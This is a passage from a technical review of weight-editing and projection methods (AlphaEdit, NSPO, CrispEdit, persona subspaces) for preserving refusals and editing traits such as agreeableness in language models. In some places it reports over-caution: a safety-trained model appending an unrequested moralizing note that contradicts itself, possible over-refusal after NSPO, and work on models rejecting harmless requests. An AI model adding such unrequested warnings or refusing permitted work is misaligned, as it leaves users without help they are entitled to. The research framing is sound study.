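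GuardSpace works partly by limiting what the model learns from harmful training examples. These examples presumably have keys similar to those in the preserved set, so the projector removes most of their influence on the weights. GuardSpace therefore helps less when the training data is clean. In that case, LoRA gave 8.8% harmful replies, GuardSpace 2.8%, and AsFT, a method that penalizes updates in unsafe directions, 2.4%. When harmful examples made up 20% of the data, the figures were 60.0% for LoRA, 2.4% for GuardSpace and 20.8% for AsFT.

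The preserved set could be small. With 120 harmful prompts, 24.8% of replies were harmful, but with more than about 220 the rate settled between 4% and 6%. Three different collections of harmful prompts gave similar results.

This suggests that a few hundred harmful prompts in the preserved set could be enough to protect refusals when editing a trait such as agreeableness.

### Many steps or one

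NSPO takes many small steps, each with a new gradient, while AlphaEdit solves for the whole update at once. The algebra only partly supports crediting NSPO's success to this difference.

Suppose the training signal simply asks W to close a gap for one key of length 1, whose free part has length s. Each projected gradient step closes a fraction ηs² of whatever gap remains, where η is the step size. After n steps, the fraction closed is

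1 − (1 − ηs²)ⁿ

With s = 0.1 and η = 1, the first step closes 1% of the gap, 100 steps close 63%, and 300 steps close 95%. AlphaEdit's formula with a ridge weight of 1 closes 1% in total. Repeated steps can therefore overcome the weakening that the ridge term causes, but so can a smaller ridge weight. Neither reduces the size of the full update, and at s = 0 repeated steps have no effect.

AlphaSteer works with a one-step solution, so many steps are unnecessary. In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, which takes many steps and has no constraint, did worse on Llama. The fine-tuned model refused 68.6% of attacks, and its utility fell to 56.9%.

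The choice of target is a more convincing explanation. Sun and colleagues never checked that their target output would make a model refuse. Sheng and colleagues' vector r does make a model refuse, as the near-perfect rates without the constraint show. NSPO needs no target output. Its gradient estimates how each weight affects the score of the model's actual replies, so training can find any permitted change that leads to a refusal, even if it doesn't resemble the model's usual way of refusing.

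The number of layers may also matter. AlphaSteer acts at several layers and NSPO trains weights throughout the model, whereas Sun and colleagues changed a single MLP matrix. Separable inputs cannot explain the difference in results, because the inputs in Sun and colleagues' work were also separable.

No study varies these factors one at a time. A direct test would keep AlphaEdit's formula, apply it at several layers, and use copies of r as the gap R. An MLP block's output is added to the running vector, so in most models this edit would add r in the same place as AlphaSteer does, but through the weights. If it worked, the original failure would be due to the target or the use of a single layer, not the projector.

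For a pervasive trait such as "less agreeable", it is hard to write down V1, the target output. But a judge model can score replies for agreeableness, as in Hunter and colleagues' experiments, and reinforcement learning needs only a score. NSPO's approach could therefore remove the need for a target output. It would still require a preserved set, which is the harder problem for a pervasive trait.

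### Effects that the tests would miss

None of these studies measured tone, personality traits, or moral and political values. Zhang and colleagues measured only harmful replies and task accuracy. Dang and colleagues used general quality and preference scores, which cannot separate warmth from accuracy. The NSPO tests come closest by using AlpacaEval, but they compare NSPO's models with Alpaca-7B, a weak model that they beat more than 90% of the time. A model could therefore become noticeably colder or preachier and still win.

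The NSPO study also reports no score for refusals of harmless requests, although its appendix includes instructions for grading OR-Bench, which tests for such refusals. Llama's three-point drop on AlpacaEval could reflect some over-caution or have another cause.

One published example suggests that NSPO changes more than whether the model refuses. The user asked for a Facebook post presenting Pearl Harbor as barely a surprise attack, without mentioning the warnings that US officials ignored. The original Qwen model wrote a patriotic post about the attack. After NSPO, it wrote a post that did mention the warnings, then added a long note calling its own post misleading and historically inaccurate. In the note, the model denied that there had been clear signs of an attack, then referred to significant intelligence failures. The note would probably count as an improvement on a safety test, but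 might not on a test of tone or consistency.

The methods probably differ in how much they change other traits. AlphaSteer barely changes the activations of harmless prompts, so a model's manner in ordinary conversation should mostly survive. GuardSpace protects only the responses to harmful prompts, so task training can still change the model's manner everywhere else. NSPO's effect is harder to predict because its preserved set contains general instructions but also a lot of mathematics and code, which rarely involve warmth or tact.

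Hunter and colleagues' 24 trait tests could check these predictions. Comparing a model's results before training, after NSPO, and after GRPO without the projector would show how much safety training shifts other traits and how much of that shift the constraint prevents.

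## Other ways to define what must not change

AlphaEdit's constraint fixes the whole output vector for every preserved key, which is stricter than a trait edit requires. When a user claims that 7 × 8 = 54, a model edited to be less agreeable can produce a different output vector as long as it still answers 56. The editor can loosen the constraint by preserving the model's predictions instead of its activations, or by limiting what an edit adds to the output as well as which inputs trigger it.

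### Preserving predictions

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, begin with a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts some text. They choose capability data, meaning text on which the model should perform as before, and pose the edit as

minimize the edit loss, subject to D ≤ ε

where D measures how much the edit changes the model on the capability data and ε is a small tolerance.

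The obvious choice for D is the change in loss. Near the original weights, that change has a slope term and a curvature term, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. The slope is zero only if training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers usually stop training language models before that. Ikram and colleagues therefore use a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the slope:

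D = ℓ(new) − ℓ(old) − ⟨∇ℓ(old), new − old⟩

Here "old" and "new" are the model's outputs for one example before and after the edit, ℓ is the loss, and ∇ℓ is its slope.

A language model outputs a score for every possible next token. The usual loss is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, minus the score of the correct token. The correct token's score is a linear term, so subtracting the slope cancels it, and D no longer depends on which token is correct. D is then the KL divergence between the original and edited next-token probabilities. The constraint therefore preserves the model's original predictions on the capability data, whether or not they are correct.

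If the capability data includes warm replies, the constraint protects their warm wording along with their facts. To lower agreeableness, an editor could protect only the tokens that carry content, such as "56", and leave out the praise. W's outputs at earlier tokens could then change as long as "56" stayed as likely as before, a condition that ΔK0 = 0 cannot express.

### From curvature to a projector

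With the slope gone, D is approximately

½(θ − θ₀)ᵀG(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ and θ are the original and edited weights. G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, is the average of JᵀHJ over the capability data. J records how the outputs respond to each weight, and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. Moving the weights along an eigenvector of G with a small eigenvalue barely changes the predictions.

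G is far too large to store. In LLaMA-3-8B, one matrix W has about 59 million weights, so its block of G has more than 10¹⁵ entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the block with two much smaller matrices. One is the average of kkᵀ over the keys, the same information that AlphaEdit uses. The other is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a token with respect to W's output vector. It shows which output directions affect the predictions. The curvature for a weight change that reads one input direction and writes one output direction is then

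curvature ≈ input eigenvalue × output eigenvalue

Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the edit loss for W.
2. Rewrite it in terms of the input and output eigenvectors, so that each entry stands for one pair of directions.
3. Set an entry to zero if the product of its two eigenvalues is above a cut-off.
4. Convert the result back and use it to update W.

A setting γ determines the cut-off. At γ = 0.9, the blocked pairs account for about 90% of the total curvature. The Adam optimizer then uses the projected gradient to update the weights, and it can move them slightly outside the permitted directions, as it can in NSPO.

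### Why AlphaEdit is stricter

Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, every update in AlphaEdit's exact null space is also in the null space of G. If ΔW returns zero for every preserved key, the layer's outputs for those keys don't change, so neither do the final predictions, and the curvature along that update is zero. An update in the null space of G may still be outside AlphaEdit's, because it can change the layer's outputs in a way that doesn't affect the final predictions.

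The proof shows that G permits at least as much as AlphaEdit, but not how much more. If the predictions depend even slightly on every output direction, the exact null space of the K-FAC version of G is the same as AlphaEdit's. Any practical advantage then depends on which near-zero directions each method treats as free.

Suppose preserved inputs rely heavily on one key direction, with an eigenvalue of 1, and the predictions barely respond to one output direction, with an eigenvalue of 0.001. AlphaEdit blocks every update that acts on this key direction. CrispEdit with a cut-off of 0.01 allows such an update if it changes only the insensitive output direction, because the product of the two eigenvalues, 0.001, is below the cut-off. CrispEdit may therefore still allow some updates even if the preserved keys span the whole space.

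With these thresholds, AlphaEdit can also be the more permissive method. It allows changes in a key direction with an eigenvalue of 0.009, but if the output eigenvalue is 100, the product is 0.9 and CrispEdit blocks the change. BetaEdit's leakage penalty also discourages changes in such key directions, but it doesn't account for how much each output direction matters.

### CrispEdit and AlphaEdit on facts

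Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from each of three collections of facts. GPT-4o mini judged the model's free-form answers. In the table, ability is the average score on five tests: general knowledge, following instructions, truthfulness, science questions and school mathematics. It was 64.2% before editing.

| Facts | Method | Edits correct, question-and-answer prompt (%) | Edits correct, question alone (%) | Ability (%) |
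|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 46.5 |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 63.8 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 63.4 |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 55.8 |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 64.1 |

CrispEdit preserved ability far better than AlphaEdit on all three collections, and took minutes rather than hours. But on CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, its edits showed less often than AlphaEdit's when the prompt contained only the question. On WikiBigEdit, adding an instruction to answer and the labels "Q" and "A" raised CrispEdit's success from 28.4% to 77.0%. Such dependence on format would be a serious weakness in a trait edit, because a trait should show however the user writes.

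The methods differ in more than their constraints. CrispEdit trains layers 19 to 23 by gradient descent, while AlphaEdit computes its update directly and normally edits layers 4 to 8 of this model. A small experiment isolates the constraint better. The researchers trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, projecting each step in one of several ways. Projectors built from curvature gave a better trade-off between the old task and the new one than a projector built from activations.

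The projector also matters in the language model. Fine-tuning with no projection got 46.8% of ZsRE edits right with the question-and-answer prompt and lowered the mathematics score from 73.5% to 50.0%. CrispEdit with a capability set of only 100 samples got 74.2% right and scored 75.0% in mathematics. Increasing the set to 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text reduced edit success only slightly, to 69.9%, and did not clearly improve the model's abilities.

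Ikram and colleagues report that CrispEdit reduces capability by less than 1% on average, but on the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, average ability fell by between four and seven points. After the ZsRE edits, the model's instruction-following score fell from 48.3% to 32.8%, while its school mathematics score stayed at about 58%. AlphaEdit did far worse on this model, scoring 12.4% on instruction following. CrispEdit's instruction-following score may have dropped because its capability data comes from Wikipedia, which contains few instructions.

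### Using curvature for safety or style

In the February 2026 version of *CrispEdit*, Ikram and colleagues listed safety and changes to response style as future work. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version adds "safety unlearning tasks" to the benchmarks on which the method succeeded with little loss of capability. The lay summary of that version describes teaching a model to abstain from certain questions, which is a conditional disposition.

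*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) also applies curvature to safety, to repair models that fine-tuning has made less safe. The method raises the loss on harmful replies while using second-order information to preserve performance on the fine-tuned task. Bach and colleagues report fewer harmful replies and equal or better usefulness across several model families. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used a curvature projector to change a personality trait or response style.

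A measured loss protects only the behavior in its data, so a trait edit would need capability data that covers the model's other dispositions. To protect honesty, for example, the editor would have to add honest replies to weak business plans and decide which words in those replies count as content. That may be easier than finding conversations that show honesty without agreeableness, but the editor still has to specify that honesty should be protected.

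The choice of which tokens to include in the curvature calculation can have large effects. When Ikram and colleagues left out prompt tokens when calculating curvature for earlier edits, edit success fell from 71.1% to 12%, although they also raised the number of edits per round from 100 to 500. They suspect the drop came from K-FAC's assumption that tokens are independent. Counting only the content words in a reply could run into the same problem, since earlier words influence later ones.

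Adding a safety loss to the training objective may not be enough either. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026), unlearning by gradient ascent made a secret harder to extract but destroyed the model's refusals, even though the objective included a safety term. The paper attributes this to updates along directions where the safety loss has high curvature. A projector built from refusals would block those directions instead of weighing safety against forgetting, but only where the quadratic approximation holds. A large edit can move the weights so far that the original curvature is no longer accurate.

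### Limiting what an edit can write

AlphaEdit restricts which inputs trigger an edit but not what the edit can write to W's output. *Moir* shows that an output-side factor in the objective cancels out of the solutions for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, so measuring output errors differently wouldn't add this restriction. If the editor weights content errors more heavily in both the editing and preservation terms, the same matrix multiplies every term when the derivative is set to zero, and it cancels if it is invertible. Protecting content therefore requires a separate restriction on the output.

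The simplest two-sided update is

ΔW = QΔP

where P is AlphaEdit's projector and Q is a second projector that keeps only the permitted output directions. For a preserved key, PK0 = 0, so nothing changes. For any other key, the output can change only in the directions that Q leaves open. Steer2Edit is the special case with a single output direction and no P.

Solving for this update takes little extra work. Part of the gap R lies outside the directions Q allows, and no permitted update can close it. The best update is therefore AlphaEdit's solution with QR in place of R:

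ΔW = QRK1ᵀP(K1K1ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The editor can compute the ordinary update and multiply it on the left by Q. With the least-squares objective here, each output direction has its own independent solution, so removing one doesn't affect the others. On the input side, deleting forbidden entries from a finished update made the edit fall short of its target, because several entries of a key contribute to the same output.

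### A two-dimensional example

Suppose W's output has two entries, the first for manner (higher means warmer) and the second for content. Let the manner row of W be (1, 1) and the content row (2, 1). The preserved key is (1, 0), with output (1, 2). The key for the user's wrong sum is (0.6, 0.8), with output (1.4, 2).

The editor takes the target output from blunter replies, some of which are also less accurate. The target is (0.6, 1.5), so the gap R is (−0.8, −0.5). The editor wants only the change in manner, not the change in content. P keeps only the second entry of a key, which is zero in the preserved key, and Q keeps only the manner entry of an output.

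| Smallest update that closes the permitted gap | Manner, wrong sum | Content, wrong sum | Manner, preserved key | Content, preserved key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No constraint | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| P only | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Q only | 0.6 | 2 | 0.52 | 2 |
| Both | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Using P alone protects the preserved input but lets the edit damage the content of the edited reply. Q alone protects content on both inputs, but the model also becomes cooler on the preserved input. When both are used, the update changes only the second weight in the manner row, lowering it from 1 to 0.

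For a pervasive trait, using both can be too strict. If the preserved conversations include a second key, (0, 1), they span the plane, P becomes zero, and QΔP permits no edit. But the editor wants the manner of those conversations to change and only their content to stay the same. That calls for the weaker condition

(I − Q)ΔW K0 = 0

which any update of the form QΔ₁ + (I − Q)Δ₂P satisfies. The first part may change manner on every input, while the second may change content only through unused key directions. CrispEdit's test on pairs of directions can produce a similar pattern, but it chooses the pairs by their effect on predictions, without labeling any of them as manner or content.

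### Methods that restrict the output

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* restricts both the input and output sides of a weight update, but to remove facts rather than to edit traits or values. It finds the directions common to many activations and those common to many output gradients, and removes both sets of directions before computing the update. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced accuracy on dangerous biological facts 30 times as much as another method, Circuit Breakers, when measured after an attack to recover those facts.

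*RefusalGuard* (2026) preserves refusals during fine-tuning by protecting an output subspace with a penalty instead of a projector. The penalty is the squared length of each activation change's component in the refusal subspace. RefusalGuard reduced the success of attacks more than the other methods compared, on both models tested. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) removes the refusal component from training updates for the opposite purpose, to stop models from rejecting harmless requests. It proves that, to a first approximation and under a checkable condition, the projected update causes a smaller increase in the model's preference for refusing than the unprojected update does.

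These methods protect or avoid a disposition that the researchers had already located. A Q for agreeableness would be harder to build because it would have to allow changes to manner and block changes to everything else. This works only if manner and content occupy different directions.

### Separating a persona from content

The closest test of this is *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* (October 2026), in which Malik and ElSherief looked for the directions that represent a persona, such as an assistant that uses emoji or one that is frustrated. They gave two models 350 mathematics problems, with and without an instruction to adopt the persona, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two versions apart, removed the direction it used, and trained another on what remained.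 They repeated this until the classifiers did no better than chance.

The removed directions form the persona subspace, and the rest of the activation space is treated as content. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 20, each persona took between 18 and 23 directions out of 4,096. During inference, the method splits each activation h into a persona part and a content part and rescales the first:

h′ = h_content + βh_persona

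A β above 1 should strengthen the persona, and a β below 1 should weaken it. The weights stay unchanged.

The independence tests support only a linear separation. On held-out examples, linear classifiers given only the content part identified the persona with 49% to 55% accuracy, which is close to chance. Non-linear classifiers reached 63% to 79%. Later layers of a language model are also non-linear, so they might be able to use the remaining persona information.

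These tests measure whether the persona leaks into the content subspace. An editor building Q also needs to know whether content leaks into the persona subspace, because Q would leave that subspace open to edits. For the emoji persona, Malik and ElSherief found that the later directions mainly helped erase concepts associated with content, so part of the persona subspace may carry content.

The effect on generated text was strongest for style and cultural identity. The table shows the change in persona score, in percent, on mathematics problems with Llama. The comparison method adds a fixed vector equal to the difference between average activations with and without the persona.

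| Persona | Subspace, weaken | Subspace, strengthen | Fixed vector, weaken | Fixed vector, strengthen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian culture | −79.1 | +93.0 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Emoji | −54.0 | +71.4 | −16.7 | +30.0 |
| Responding in Chinese | −44.4 | +6.6 | −51.3 | +0.6 |
| Capital letters | −15.4 | +15.3 | −21.5 | +15.1 |
| Frustrated | −12.3 | +6.3 | −6.0 | +5.8 |
| Refusing to answer | −4.3 | +1.1 | −21.6 | +0.5 |

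Of these, frustration and refusal are the closest to dispositions, and the subspace method changed them least. Neither refusal result was statistically significant, and the fixed vector weakened refusals much more. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace method weakened frustration by 52.6% but failed to strengthen it, and again had no significant effect on refusals.

The method preserved content fairly well. When Malik and ElSherief applied the Chinese subspace to a different set of mathematics problems, the content score changed by 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for the fixed vector, and the method kept 85% of its control over the persona. The emoji subspace changed content even less on general instructions, by 0.006, but it also lost 77% of its control there, so this result is weaker evidence of separation.

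They also tested suppressing one instruction among several, a ban on commas. At the strongest suppression, compliance with the ban fell by 44%, while compliance with the other instructions stayed within 8%. Scores for the task itself varied by up to 20%, so content was not fully protected.

The prompts stated all six personas explicitly, and the tests used short conversations with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method scales a persona that is already present. None of the six is a Big Five trait, and a model's default agreeableness, with no instruction to be agreeable, might have a different structure.

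### From a persona subspace to a weight edit

In most models, W's output is added directly to the running vector, so an editor could use a persona subspace found there as Q. Scaling the persona part of one layer's contribution gives the weight update

ΔW = (β − 1)QW

This edit changes manner on every input and, if the subspace contains no content, does not change the content part of W's output. It is weaker than scaling the persona at inference because it changes only W's contribution to the running vector, which also contains contributions from attention and earlier layers. No published study appears to have tested this edit, or the full QΔP, on a disposition.

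Q covers only the output of the layer being edited, so even a perfect Q wouldn't guarantee that the reply's content stays the same. The next layer receives a running vector with a different manner component and can turn that difference into a change of content. CrispEdit's curvature accounts for such effects approximately, because it includes the effect of W's output on the predictions.

An editor must also identify the directions to protect before building Q, and a broad subspace for manner may contain several traits. If that subspace contains both warmth and sycophancy, an edit to warmth can still change sycophancy. The editor could protect a direction for sycophancy as well, but only after finding one that differs from the direction for warmth.
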